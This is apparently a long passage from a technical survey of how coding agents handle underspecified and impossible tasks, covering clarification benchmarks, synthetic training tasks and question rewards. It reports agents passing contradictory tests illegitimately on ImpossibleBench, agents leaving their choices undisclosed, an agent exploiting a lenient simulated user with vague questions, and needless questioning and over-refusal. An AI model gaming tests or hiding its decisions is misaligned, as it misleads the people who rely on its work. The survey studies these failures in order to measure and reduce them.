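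In Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, most gaps are invisible at the start. The benchmark has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, each with three to five blockers that the agent discovers as it explores. Missing information accounts for 42% of the blockers, ambiguity for 36% and contradictions for 22%. A simulated user can resolve every one of them, so even the contradictions call for a question. The results on the software tasks, in percent, count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

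| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Blockers it asked about | Questions that hit a blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |

The collapse makes the agents' questioning look worse than it is, because the tasks are designed so that an agent can hardly pass without resolving every blocker. If an agent finds each of four blockers with probability 0.35, independently, it finds all four in 0.35⁴ = 1.5% of attempts, and has about a 4% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. An agent that found 80% of the blockers would find all four in only 41% of attempts.

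Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the database, and the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the task description. An agent can therefore look for contradictions before it starts work, but many gaps become visible only when it reads the code or data.

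### What the answers are worth

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also ran their underspecified issues with agents required to ask questions, which a simulated user with access to the full issue answered. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Some of this gain came from learning file locations rather than requirements, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing and would name them if asked. Sonnet 4 rarely asked for file names. It explored the codebase first and asked roughly four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six and got about as much information.

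Another approach has a separate agent decide whether to ask. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used different agents to look for missing information and to write code, and tested them on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. Fang and colleagues tried the same approach on contest problems and got a smaller benefit. Averaged over four models, it raised the share of missing details asked about from 19% to 24%, but the share of questions that were about a missing detail fell from 42% to 33%.

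The newest results come from *SWE-Clar*, which has 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. Every request is incomplete, but none is meant to be impossible. The instructions tell the agent to clarify the request before writing code, and it can ask any number of questions. The results therefore measure how well agents question a client when told to, but not whether they would ask unprompted.

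GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%. The benchmark also compares three levels of information for two cheaper models:

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | Complete requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Most of the successes in these projects depended on the agents asking questions, but the agents stopped asking too early. Depending on the model, they had fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they decided to start coding. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, 3% to 6% of the agents' later statements about it were wrong.

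Pass rates fell when agents could switch back and forth between asking and coding, from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. *SWE-Clar* suggests that the agents may have confused outdated assumptions with current requirements. This is a problem for tasks like those of Trinh and colleagues, where some gaps appear only during the work. But the agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the project files before asking, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in *Ambig-SWE*. Reading first, then asking, then coding fits the results of all three studies, although an agent still needs a way to reopen a question when it finds something unexpected.

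### Choices that agents make without telling anyone

Few studies check whether agents state their assumptions when they don't ask for clarification. Fang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, 40 small tasks from the histories of six Python projects, half of them underspecified and half clear. They asked the agent to explain each change briefly. For every decision it reported, they checked whether it said what the request had left open, what it chose, and what else the request could have meant.

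The agent reported 70 decisions. It identified what the request had left open in only three of them (4.3%), gave an alternative in five (7.1%), and included all three parts in two (2.9%). The rates would be somewhat higher for the underspecified tasks alone, because a decision on a clear task may have nothing to disclose. Still, a requester reading these reports would usually learn what the agent did but not that there had been a choice.

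A plugin that reviewed the changes and wrote the report in a fixed structure raised the share with all three parts to 46.3%. The agent hadn't reported 116 of the 262 decisions that the plugin collected, and the plugin found those by reviewing the code. This suggests that better wording alone won't fix the reports.

### Impossible tasks

ImpossibleBench, from Zhong and colleagues, is the main source of figures on impossible tasks. It contains impossible variants of 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 hard contest problems. In the one-off variants, a test contradicts the task description, and in the conflicting variants, two tests contradict each other. An agent can't pass legitimately, so the ideal pass rate is 0%.

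GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, although it had instructions to stop and explain if a test was flawed. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Agents generally passed the impossible version of a SWE-bench task more often when the original was easier.

The conflicting variants are the safer measure. A one-off alteration can change a test of behaviour that the issue never mentions, as in the SymPy matrix example. In that case, an agent that passes the altered test breaks no written requirement, but passing two incompatible tests can't be excused in this way.

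The instructions and the set-up both changed the rates:

- On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under the strict one. For o3 the strict prompt still left 33%.
- On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.
- Letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised illegitimate passes from 33% to 38%, averaged over all models. It also raised honest passes on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.
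- Hiding the tests brought illegitimate passes close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

The option to flag a task for a person affected some models more than others. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, it cut GPT-5's rate of illegitimate passes from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

An agent that raises the flag on a solvable task ends a run that might have succeeded. Zhong and colleagues call the loss on the original tasks relatively small and recommend the option. The loss will differ between agents, though, so anyone who adds a flag should test it on solvable tasks too. The fall in illegitimate passes also doesn't show that the agents understood the problem, since an agent could raise the flag after misreading a correct test.

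These models are all from 2025. The newer Claude models in Shashank's study usually named the planted conflict but wrote a program anyway. This failure differs from the one ImpossibleBench counts, because these models at least warned the requester.

### How an agent can score well by always asking or always reporting

The benchmarks cover different states, and none of them mixes clear, underspecified and impossible tasks and requires a different response to each:

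| Benchmark | Clear tasks | Underspecified tasks | Contradictions | What the agent should do about a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalComm | For comparison | Yes | Yes | Ask |
| Ambig-SWE | Yes | Yes | No | Ask |
| Ask or Assume? | For comparison | Yes | No | Ask |
| ClarifyCodeBench | 80 | 419 | No | Ask |
| HiL-Bench | For comparison | Yes | Yes | Ask |
| SWE-Clar | For comparison | Yes | No | Ask |
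| ImpossibleBench | For comparison | No | Yes | Anything except pass the tests |

An agent that asked a question on every task would have a perfect question rate on HumanEvalComm, and one that flagged every task would have a perfect score on ImpossibleBench's altered tasks. This makes some reported improvements hard to interpret. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised a model's question rate on a later version of HumanEvalComm to 64%, but a high question rate on defective problems doesn't show that the model can tell them from clear ones.

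Suppose two agents each attempt 100 clear, 100 ambiguous and 100 impossible tasks, where nobody can change the requirements of the impossible ones. The right responses are a program, a question or stated assumption, and an infeasibility report. The counts are invented:

| Task | Agent | Program only | Question or stated assumption | Infeasibility report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
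| Clear | B | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | A | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Ambiguous | B | 22 | 72 | 6 |
| Impossible | A | 5 | 85 | 10 |
| Impossible | B | 15 | 20 | 65 |

On a benchmark of ambiguous tasks, A scores 90% and B scores 72%. On a benchmark of impossible tasks that counts only illegitimate passes, A has at most 5% and B at most 15%. A wins both times, but the full table gives a different picture:

| Error | A | B |
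|---|---|---|
| Clear tasks that didn't get a plain program | 60/100 = 60% | 12/100 = 12% |
| Ambiguous tasks that got a silent guess | 5/100 = 5% | 22/100 = 22% |
| Impossible tasks that didn't get a report | 90/100 = 90% | 35/100 = 35% |
| Possible tasks that the agent called impossible | 15/200 = 7.5% | 10/200 = 5% |
| Questions and assumptions on tasks that weren't ambiguous | 135/225 = 60% | 28/100 = 28% |

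A asks for clarification on almost all of the unclear tasks and half of the clear ones. It gives the right response on 140 of the 300 tasks, while B does so on 225.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead when the mix of tasks is realistic. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tasks are clear, 80 are ambiguous and 20 are impossible. An agent that always writes a program and never flags a problem is right 90% of the time, while B, with the same rates as above, is right 86% of the time. Since the agent that never flags a problem ranks higher on overall accuracy, anyone judging or training agents on such a mix needs separate error rates for clear, ambiguous and impossible tasks.

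As with SpecGuard's flags, most of B's infeasibility reports would be false on this mix. About 13 of 54 would be true, and 36 would be on clear tasks. For half of them to be true, B would have to cut its false-report rate on clear tasks from 4% to about 0.9%.

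## Making training tasks whose right response is known in advance

Labelling coding tasks by hand as clear, underspecified or impossible is slow, and the labels in existing benchmarks are often doubtful. People who train coding agents can avoid most of this work by changing one thing in a solved task. They then know what the agent lacks, and so which response is right. But the label is wrong if the change doesn't have the intended effect, so each kind of change needs its own checks.

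### Five versions of the rounding task

Suppose the shop's solved task asks for two functions. The function f rounds an amount in euros to the nearest whole number, and the description includes the phrase "halves go away from zero". The function g converts a dollar price to euros at the shop's own rate in `rates.csv`, then calls f. The agent sees two tests, f(2.4)==2 and f(2.5)==3. The shop books refunds as negative amounts, and nothing in the repository except the phrase about halves shows how to round them.

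| Version | Change | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | Write both functions |
| Decision removed | Delete "halves go away from zero" | Ask whether −2.5 becomes −2 or −3, or state an assumption |
| Decision recoverable | Delete the same words, but add invoice code that rounds −2.50 to −3 | Write both functions, follow the invoice code and mention it |
| Requirements in conflict | Change the test f(2.4)==2 to f(2.5)==2 | Write an infeasibility report that names the two tests |
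| Prerequisite taken away | Delete `rates.csv` | Write an infeasibility report that names the missing file, with f as a labelled partial result |

The five versions use only two descriptions, one with the words about halves and one without. An agent that reads only the description can respond correctly to at most two versions, if a report counts only when it names the right problem. To do better, it has to read the tests and the files.

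The words deleted from a task also answer the clarifying question an agent should ask. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this in 516 tasks made by altering solved ones in simulated shopping, music and other apps. It stores the removed details as question-and-answer pairs, so a program can check which ones an agent asked about.

They also check automatically that two changes to the same task don't interfere. In the shop, deleting the words about halves creates an open decision, and changing f(2.5)==3 to f(2.5)==2 creates a conflict with those words. A trainer who makes both changes gets no conflict, because rounding halves to the nearest even number satisfies what is left.

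### Checking that a removed decision matters

A deletion doesn't always leave a decision open. For example, the rounding task would stay clear if the shop never passed negative amounts to f.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, check deletions by running agents on the altered tasks several times. Their results for 233 altered versions of 13 simulated office tasks were:

| Result of the trials | Label | Altered tasks |
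|---|---|---|
| Every run fails | Outcome-critical | 146 |
| Some runs succeed and the end results vary | Divergent | 54 |
| Every run succeeds | Benign | 15 |
| Every run fails in the same way, having completed a different but valid task | New task | 18 |

33 of the deletions, or 14%, did not have the intended effect. For example, deleting the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" creates a new task. The shorter request is clear, and an agent that carries it out has done nothing wrong.

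Failed runs are good evidence only if agents can do the original task. For coding tasks, Pu and colleagues required each of three models to solve the full version at least once in three attempts. For the office tasks, they required only that agents pass half of the intermediate checks on average. Some of the 146 failures may therefore not have been caused by the deletion.

Successful runs are harder to interpret because the agents may have found the missing detail in the repository, or they may all have made the same lucky guess. Only the first makes the decision recoverable, so the trainer has to search for the detail directly. For *AM-Bench*, a benchmark of 48 tasks with six underspecified versions each, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the request and the tools' names, descriptions, outputs and error messages in each version with those in the full task. In a codebase, the search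 should also cover tests, documentation and version history.

Convention can also fill in a missing detail. Deleting "in ascending order" from a request to sort a list leaves two possible readings, but most programmers would assume ascending order and find a clarifying question annoying.

Versions that fail this check are still useful. *A Small Model Asks Better*, a study of clarifying questions in conversational search, found that models asked to write ambiguous questions often wrote ones whose ambiguity was resolved by the earlier conversation. The researchers kept some of these as difficult examples of clear questions. Similarly, a trainer who finds evidence of the deleted decision in the repository can relabel the deletion as "decision recoverable."

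### Checking that a planted conflict leaves no program

It is easy to show that f(2.5)==3 and f(2.5)==2 conflict. A conflict between a test and the description needs more care, because an instruction to follow the description over the tests would resolve it. The altered test must also check behaviour that the description specifies, which some of ImpossibleBench's do not. Otherwise, training will penalize correct programs.

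Models that plant defects often fail to make the task unsolvable. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had models rewrite competition mathematics problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting information or adding impossible conditions. Two of the authors reviewed 300 samples and judged 87% of o3-mini's changes valid, but only 67% of GPT-4o's. Many of GPT-4o's problems still had an answer or were obviously broken. The reviewers' agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the "unanswerable" label can be uncertain even when experts check it.

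### Taking away a prerequisite: FeasiGen and HERA-Bench

FeasiGen, by Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, removes prerequisites automatically. It works on tasks where the agent has a fixed list of tools, such as one that looks up a customer and one that issues a refund:

1. Three models attempt the original task.
2. If they succeed, FeasiGen lists the tools that each successful run used.
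3. It removes every tool that appears in all the lists.

The removed set C contains the tools that appear in all k successful runs, so C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ, where Sⱼ is the set of tools in successful run j. Removing these tools produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 original ones. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 for any remaining way to complete the task and confirmed 268 (94.7%) as infeasible.

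In eight of the other 15, an equivalent tool remained. FeasiGen had removed a dictionary, for example, but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two, the request already contained the value that the missing tool would have looked up. The annotators gave no clear reason for the last five. A tool that every successful run used may still be unnecessary, because three models can all solve a task the same way even when other ways would work.

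Removing tools works less well for coding agents. An agent with a command line can write a substitute for most missing tools or libraries, but it can't work out the shop's private exchange rate. The rate has to be private because a model might remember it if `rates.csv` held a published rate for a known date. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model gave the correct answer to a supposedly infeasible task, and in 91 it had answered without calling any tool. They suspect that the models remembered answers from public benchmarks.

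The agent might also restore the deleted file from version history. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, classifies a task as feasible if an authorized repair would let the agent finish it. An environment that broke by accident counts as a construction defect, so a trainer shouldn't keep it as a ready-made impossible task.

HERA-Bench has stricter checks. It consists of 60 pairs of tool-use tasks, which Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *HERA*. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and the same tools, and only the data or the behaviour of a tool differs. To accept a pair, the researchers require that:

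- a separate solver has completed the feasible version using only the tools that the agent will have
- undoing the change makes the infeasible version solvable again
- irrelevant changes of a similar kind leave the task feasible
- a search for other tools, recovery steps and permitted routes finds no way to complete the infeasible version

A failed attempt doesn't count as evidence that a task is infeasible. The authors also reviewed all the pairs by hand and revised them where necessary.

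In one pair of tasks, a team must postpone outdoor work if the forecast temperature reaches 95°F, the chance of rain exceeds 40% or winds may exceed 20 mph. In the feasible version, the forecast is for 93°F, no chance of rain and winds up to 10 mph, so the work goes ahead. In the infeasible version, the chance of rain is missing, and the forecast tool reports that the agent can't recover it. The agent should report the rest of the forecast and explain why it can't decide. The missing figure matters only because neither the temperature nor the wind requires postponement; at 96°F, the team would have to postpone whatever the chance of rain.

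Scoring the two tasks together prevents an agent from doing well by always giving the same response. Suppose an agent can't tell the versions apart and acts with probability p on each. It gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, and an agent that always acts or always stops scores 0. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this score in *AgentAbstain*, a set of 263 pairs. They also have a model from a different developer search for counterexamples to each claim that the agent should stop. Three annotators rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed.

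The paired score can reveal a false improvement. When Luo and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna to stop when appropriate, it stopped correctly on 68% of the infeasible tasks, up from 62%. But it completed fewer of the feasible ones, and the share of pairs in which it got both tasks right fell from 48% to 47%. They then used failures on a separate set of 50 training pairs to revise the agent's harness, without changing the model. This raised correct stops to 83%, completed feasible tasks from 68% to 77%, and the share of pairs with both right to 70%.

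### What ClarifyCoder's synthetic data taught a model

ClarifyCoder trains on altered coding problems. Wu and colleagues had Google's Gemini rewrite the 10,000 problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. This produced 29,896 altered problems, roughly 10,000 for each defect. Gemini then wrote clarifying questions from both versions of each problem, but was told not to mention the original.

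They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder to reproduce these questions. The table shows its results, in percent, on altered HumanEval problems before and after fine-tuning. The last column is the share of problems it solved after receiving answers to any questions it asked.

| Defect | Asked a question | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 15 → 63 | 48 → 24 |
| Incomplete | 51 → 76 | 32 → 32 |
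| Contradictory | 2 → 49 | 67 → 36 |

The model asked questions far more often but solved fewer of the ambiguous and contradictory problems. One likely reason is that the new examples end with a question, so the model never practised using the answer. Its success on the original, clear HumanEval problems hardly changed (74% before, 75% after). Wu and colleagues don't report how often it asked needless questions about these problems.

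Their check on the data was also weak. They measured how hard the text was for a language model to predict, and found the altered problems harder than the clarifying questions. But a long programming exercise may be harder to predict than a short question even without a defect, and they didn't compare the altered problems with the originals. The measure also doesn't show whether a problem still has two readings, or whether it contradicts itself so that no program can satisfy it.

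The training data also pairs every defect, including contradictions, with a question, so a model trained on it gets no practice at writing an infeasibility report or at using a detail it can find in the repository.

### When the wording gives the answer away

An agent may learn to recognize signs of editing instead of the defect itself. Song and colleagues warn that a model told to add an impossible condition to a simple clock problem may write "25:15 o'clock", so they let the model decline to alter a problem. One of ClarifyCoder's test problems stops mid-sentence, after "two distinct elements in the list that". The fine-tuned model correctly replied that the description seemed incomplete, but real requesters rarely leave such an obvious clue.

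Agents can notice missing information more easily than vague wording. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas removing the information completely may prompt them to ask. A training set should include tasks with vague wording and tasks with missing information.

A trainer can test for telltale wording by training a simple classifier to tell the versions apart using only the description. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a classifier tried to tell synthetic dialogues from real ones. It scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, but mostly because the synthetic dialogues were longer by design. With dialogues of equal length, it came within 0.06 to 0.09 of its score on randomly labelled data.

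A detectable difference in training data doesn't always affect what a model learns. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) found no sign that a model trained on synthetic data with slight statistical traces relied on those traces more than a model trained on paraphrased data. This is weak evidence, because the models answered only 28% to 30% of four-option questions correctly, barely above chance.

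The rounding versions avoid most of this problem because they share their descriptions. If a model has to rewrite the description for one version, it should also rewrite the description for the unchanged version, so that both have the same style.

### Planted defects that are too simple

Even a valid planted defect may differ from defects in real work. Larbi and colleagues' reviewers found some of the altered descriptions unnatural, and the shortened issues in *Ambig-SWE* had less technical detail than naturally underspecified ones.

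The trainer's choice of what to delete also matters. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of underspecified software tasks, found that information about errors was most strongly associated with success, followed by implementation details and environment configuration. Abstract statements of the goal mattered less. A trainer who deletes mostly goals would therefore give the agent little practice with the gaps that matter most.

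The best safeguard is a separate test set of naturally occurring defects, such as the conflicts that Biyani and Dvijotham collected from GitHub. The test set should also exclude every version of a training task, or the agent may recognize a task whose solution it has already seen.

### When the mix teaches one response

If most training tasks call for the same response, an agent can score well by giving it every time. ClarifyCoder's results show how a one-sided measure hides this. When altered problems made up 20% of the training data, the model asked questions about 43% of the defective test problems. When they made up all of it, the figure was 57%. Wu and colleagues call the second training set the best, but this measure doesn't count needless questions.

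No single proportion works for every model. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, mixed unanswerable questions into the reinforcement learning of a search agent with 7 billion parameters. Some agents started from the ordinary model, and others first learned from 5,000 example searches. Their results on standard question sets, in percent:

| Unanswerable questions in training | Refused, ordinary start | Correct, ordinary start | Refused, after examples | Correct, after examples |
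|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 47.2 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 48.3 | 0.1 | 54.5 |
| 20 | 29.3 | 42.5 | 0.4 | 55.1 |
| 30 | 52.2 | 30.5 | 1.8 | 55.7 |

At 30%, one agent refused more than half of the questions and the other refused almost none. Perhaps the second had learned from the examples always to answer, so it refused too rarely for training to reinforce refusing. Song and colleagues also found large differences between models. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones raised correct refusals from 2% to 90% for one model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 0% to 1% for one with 1.5 billion.

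An even mix of impossible and clear tasks can also make an agent too suspicious in ordinary work. Suppose a clue appears in 90% of impossible tasks and 10% of clear ones. In training, a task with the clue is impossible 90% of the time. If only 2% of real tasks are impossible and the rest are clear, the probability falls to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. Training therefore needs many clear tasks that look suspicious, such as one with the tests f(2.5)==3 and f(−2.5)==−2, which seem inconsistent until the agent sees that halves round up.

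## Answering the agent's questions in training without a person

An agent's clarifying questions need answers during training. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) used a simulated user, a language model that plays the requester. They trained ten agents on about 2,560 attempts each, so a person would have had to be available for some 25,000 conversations.

### How a simulated user works

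The simulated user holds the hidden specification, and the agent gets only the defective version of the task. An attempt goes like this:

1. The agent reads the task and either asks a question or submits code.
2. If it asks, the simulated user finds the answer in the hidden specification and replies to that question only.
3. The agent reads the reply and chooses again.
4. Once the agent submits code, the training system runs hidden tests on it.

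Suppose the trainer deletes "halves go away from zero" from the rounding shop's specification. The agent asks whether a refund of 2.50 should round to 2 or 3, and the simulated user answers 3. The hidden tests must include f(−2.5)==−3; otherwise, an agent that guesses −2 would score as well as one that asks.

The simulated user must not do the agent's work. Rajput and Vogelstein used GPT-4o-mini as the user and told it not to volunteer information or reveal the tests or the solution. The simulated developer in *Eliciting Specifications* may not give code or symbolic formulas.

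Even with such rules, an agent can exploit a simulated user that is too cooperative. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained their agent with a simulated user that revealed the next part of its goal whenever the agent asked a vague question. The agent soon kept asking questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The researchers replaced this user with a strict one that answers such questions with "No, that's all" or asks the agent to be more specific.

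A hidden specification doesn't cover every question an agent might ask. In one of Rajput and Vogelstein's examples, the description breaks off after "return the sum of squared". The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, learned that the specification doesn't cover that case, and submitted just 0. A trained version asked what the task was. The simulated user told it to round each number up, square it and add the results, and its program passed every test.

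### Rewarding the finished program within a question budget

Rajput and Vogelstein reward the agent for working code and limit how many questions it may ask on average:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the share of hidden tests that the program passes, C is the number of questions in the attempt, and d is the budget. E[ ] is the average over attempts, so the agent can ask three questions on one task and none on the next three. The simulated user counts the separate requests in each message, so the agent can't get around the budget by putting five questions in one message. But this also gives the agent no reason to group its questions, although a real requester might prefer a single interruption.

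A trainer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each question, but would then have to try different penalties until the average came out right. Here the penalty λ adjusts itself after every batch of 32 attempts:

λ ← clip(λ + 0.1 × (n̄ − d), 0, 10)

n̄ is the average number of questions in the batch, and "clip" keeps λ between 0 and 10. With a budget of 0.75 and a batch average of 1.05, λ rises by 0.03. If the average drops to 0.65, λ falls by 0.01. λ acts much like c, the cost of asking, in the earlier rule for when a question pays, except that the training finds its value.

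For each of the agent's messages, the training procedure estimates how much better the final score was than expected (A_R) and how many more questions the agent asked than expected (A_C). It rescales both to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then reinforces the message in proportion to

A = A_R − λ × A_C

If λ is 0.5, a message with A_R = 1 and A_C = 2 gets no reinforcement. Because of the rescaling, λ sets the penalty in standard deviations, not in tests per question.

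The agent chooses between asking and answering by writing a marker, but the procedure trains it only on the text after the marker. This seems a weak way to teach an agent when to ask, because the choice changes only as a side effect of the marker and the text being produced by the same weights.

The agents started from a coding model with 7 billion parameters and trained on 303 defective problems from HumanEvalComm. Their results on 417 held-out tasks were:

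| Agent | Questions per task | Share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.856 | 0.690 |
| Budget 0.5, two runs | about 0.45 | 0.683 and 0.719 |
| Budget 0.75, first run | 0.782 | 0.761 |
| Budget 0.75, second run | 0.719 | 0.748 |
| Budget 1.0, first run | 0.859 | 0.778 |
| Budget 1.0, second run | 1.072 | 0.764 |

With a budget of 0.75, both runs passed more tests than the untrained model and asked fewer questions. With budgets of 0 and 0.25, the score fell below the untrained model's, and the agent with a budget of 0.25 still asked 0.417 questions per task. With budgets above 1.0, λ stayed near 0 and the score stopped improving.

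The two runs with a budget of 0.5 differ by 3.6 points, while the averages for budgets of 0.75 and 1.0 differ by only about 1.7 points, so I wouldn't rank 0.75 against 1.0 on this evidence.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better questions, because the agents whose budgets never took effect improved too. In one example, the untrained model asked whether "high" meant height, was told yes, and then submitted the bare expression `0.5 * a * h` where the tests needed a function. A trained agent asked nothing and wrote the function. So the training also taught ordinary coding, including the required format. When both agents asked exactly one question, the agents with a budget of 0.75 scored 7.1 points higher, but either the question or the code could explain the difference. Rajput and Vogelstein suggest training the questions alone to separate the two effects.

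### Rewarding the properties of a question

Hidden tests are easy to run on a ten-line function, but in a real repository, each set of questions would need a complete agent run of up to 30 steps before it could be scored. Even then, the score wouldn't show which question had helped. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rejected test-based reward for this reason and scored the questions directly. Their 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, only writes questions. It asks them all at once, and a separate coding agent uses the answers to do the work.

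A judge model scores each set of N questions in four stages:

| Stage | Score | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | 1 − (redundant questions / N) | Asking for details that the issue already gives, which are always easy to answer |
| Diversity | 1 − (similar questions / N) | Asking the same stock questions about every issue |
| Answerability | answerable questions / N | Asking about internals that a user can't observe |
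| Task relevance | (1/N) × Σ w(category of question i) | Asking about details that are often missing but seldom matter |

The reward is the average of the four scores:

r = ¼ × (r_non-redundancy + r_diversity + r_answerability + r_relevance)

A set of questions that fails one stage gets a reward of 0 and skips the remaining stages. The first two stages each require a score of at least 0.5. Suppose an issue states that the build fails with exit code 1, and three of the model's four questions ask for facts the issue already gives, such as that exit code. The set then scores 0.25 on non-redundancy, the first stage, and gets a reward of 0. Without that stage, those three questions could have raised the answerability score.

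The weights w reflect how strongly each kind of information predicts success, with 0.340 for error information and 0.105 for expected behaviour. The higher weight for error information makes sense for bug reports, where an error message often points to the faulty code. But "Should −2.5 become −2 or −3?" is a question about expected behaviour, so it gets less than a third of the weight of a request for an error message. If the goal is for an agent to ask about open decisions, it would be better to estimate new weights on tasks that contain such decisions.

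The coding agent then attempted 250 underspecified issues with answers to different sets of questions:

| Questions from | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Nobody, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

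CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three issues, so its main advantage is that it did as well with 41% fewer questions. Part of the difference is in what it asked about, since 26% of its questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

Unanswerable questions probably don't fully explain the drop that followed removing the answerability stage. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the drop to these questions, which they think clutter the coding agent's context. But removing the stage lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 Nano's share was also 34% and it asked twice as many questions, yet the answers still helped the agent solve 29.6% of the issues. Chance in a single training run may also have contributed to the drop.

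Every score in the published formulas is an average over the questions asked, so one good question can score as high as three, even if the issue lacks three details. The formulas also don't define a reward for asking no questions, which is the right response to a clear task, because the averages divide by the number of questions, N, which is then 0. CLARITI did ask no questions on at least one issue, and its developers regard this as a by-product of the penalties for bad questions.

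*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) directly rewards questions that cover a task's missing details, though for mathematics and medical questions rather than code. Each task has a checklist of these details. Before the last turn, the agent gets −2.0 for answering, −0.8 for a question that covers nothing on the list, 0.8 for one that covers part of it and 1.0 for one that covers all of it. On the last turn, it gets 1.0 for a correct answer, −1.0 for a wrong one and −2.0 for asking another question. If training adds up the rewards over several turns, an agent that splits a question about three details into three messages gets 2.4 instead of 1.0. The −2.0 for answering early would also penalize an agent for answering a clear task immediately, which is the right response.

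### Rewarding information and better decisions

Deng and colleagues score a question by how much easier the answer makes it to predict what the user wants. Let G be the hidden goal written out as L tokens (word pieces), x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer. The reward is

r = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

where P is the probability that the model in training assigns to the text of the goal. If the agent asks nothing, the two terms are equal and the reward is 0. A useless question can therefore earn less than silence.

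In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray leather ones and pay the difference with a gift card. When the agent asks the customer to confirm the gray leather sneakers, the average log-probability of the goal falls from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. When it asks how the customer wants to pay, the reply includes the gift card number. The log-probability rises to −2.62, and the reward is 0.65.

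They trained a questioner with 1.7 billion parameters for simulated customer service and paired it with five different agents. Asking 1.2 questions per task raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. For one of the agents, they also tried a reward from a language model that judged the questions. This lowered success from 15.4% to 13.2%, while the information reward raised it to 17.8%.

The gift card example also shows a weakness of the method. A long number is hard to guess, so learning it earns a large reward. The words "away from zero" are short and fairly predictable, so learning them earns little, even if every refund depends on them.

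Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, make a similar point about two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers reveals something about the traveller but can't help choose between the flights. Asking about an arrival deadline can. CLEAT therefore measures how much a question improves the result. It starts from one point h in a conversation, with one hidden goal, and runs the rest of the task several times in two ways. In some runs the agent first asks about a detail z, and in the others it proceeds as it normally would. The estimated value of the question is

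g(h, z) = Ū(ask about z) − Ū(proceed)

where Ū is the average task score, including any cost of asking. If three of four runs succeed after the question and one of four without it, g is 0.5. The agent may still ask questions later in the "proceed" runs, so g counts only what this question adds.

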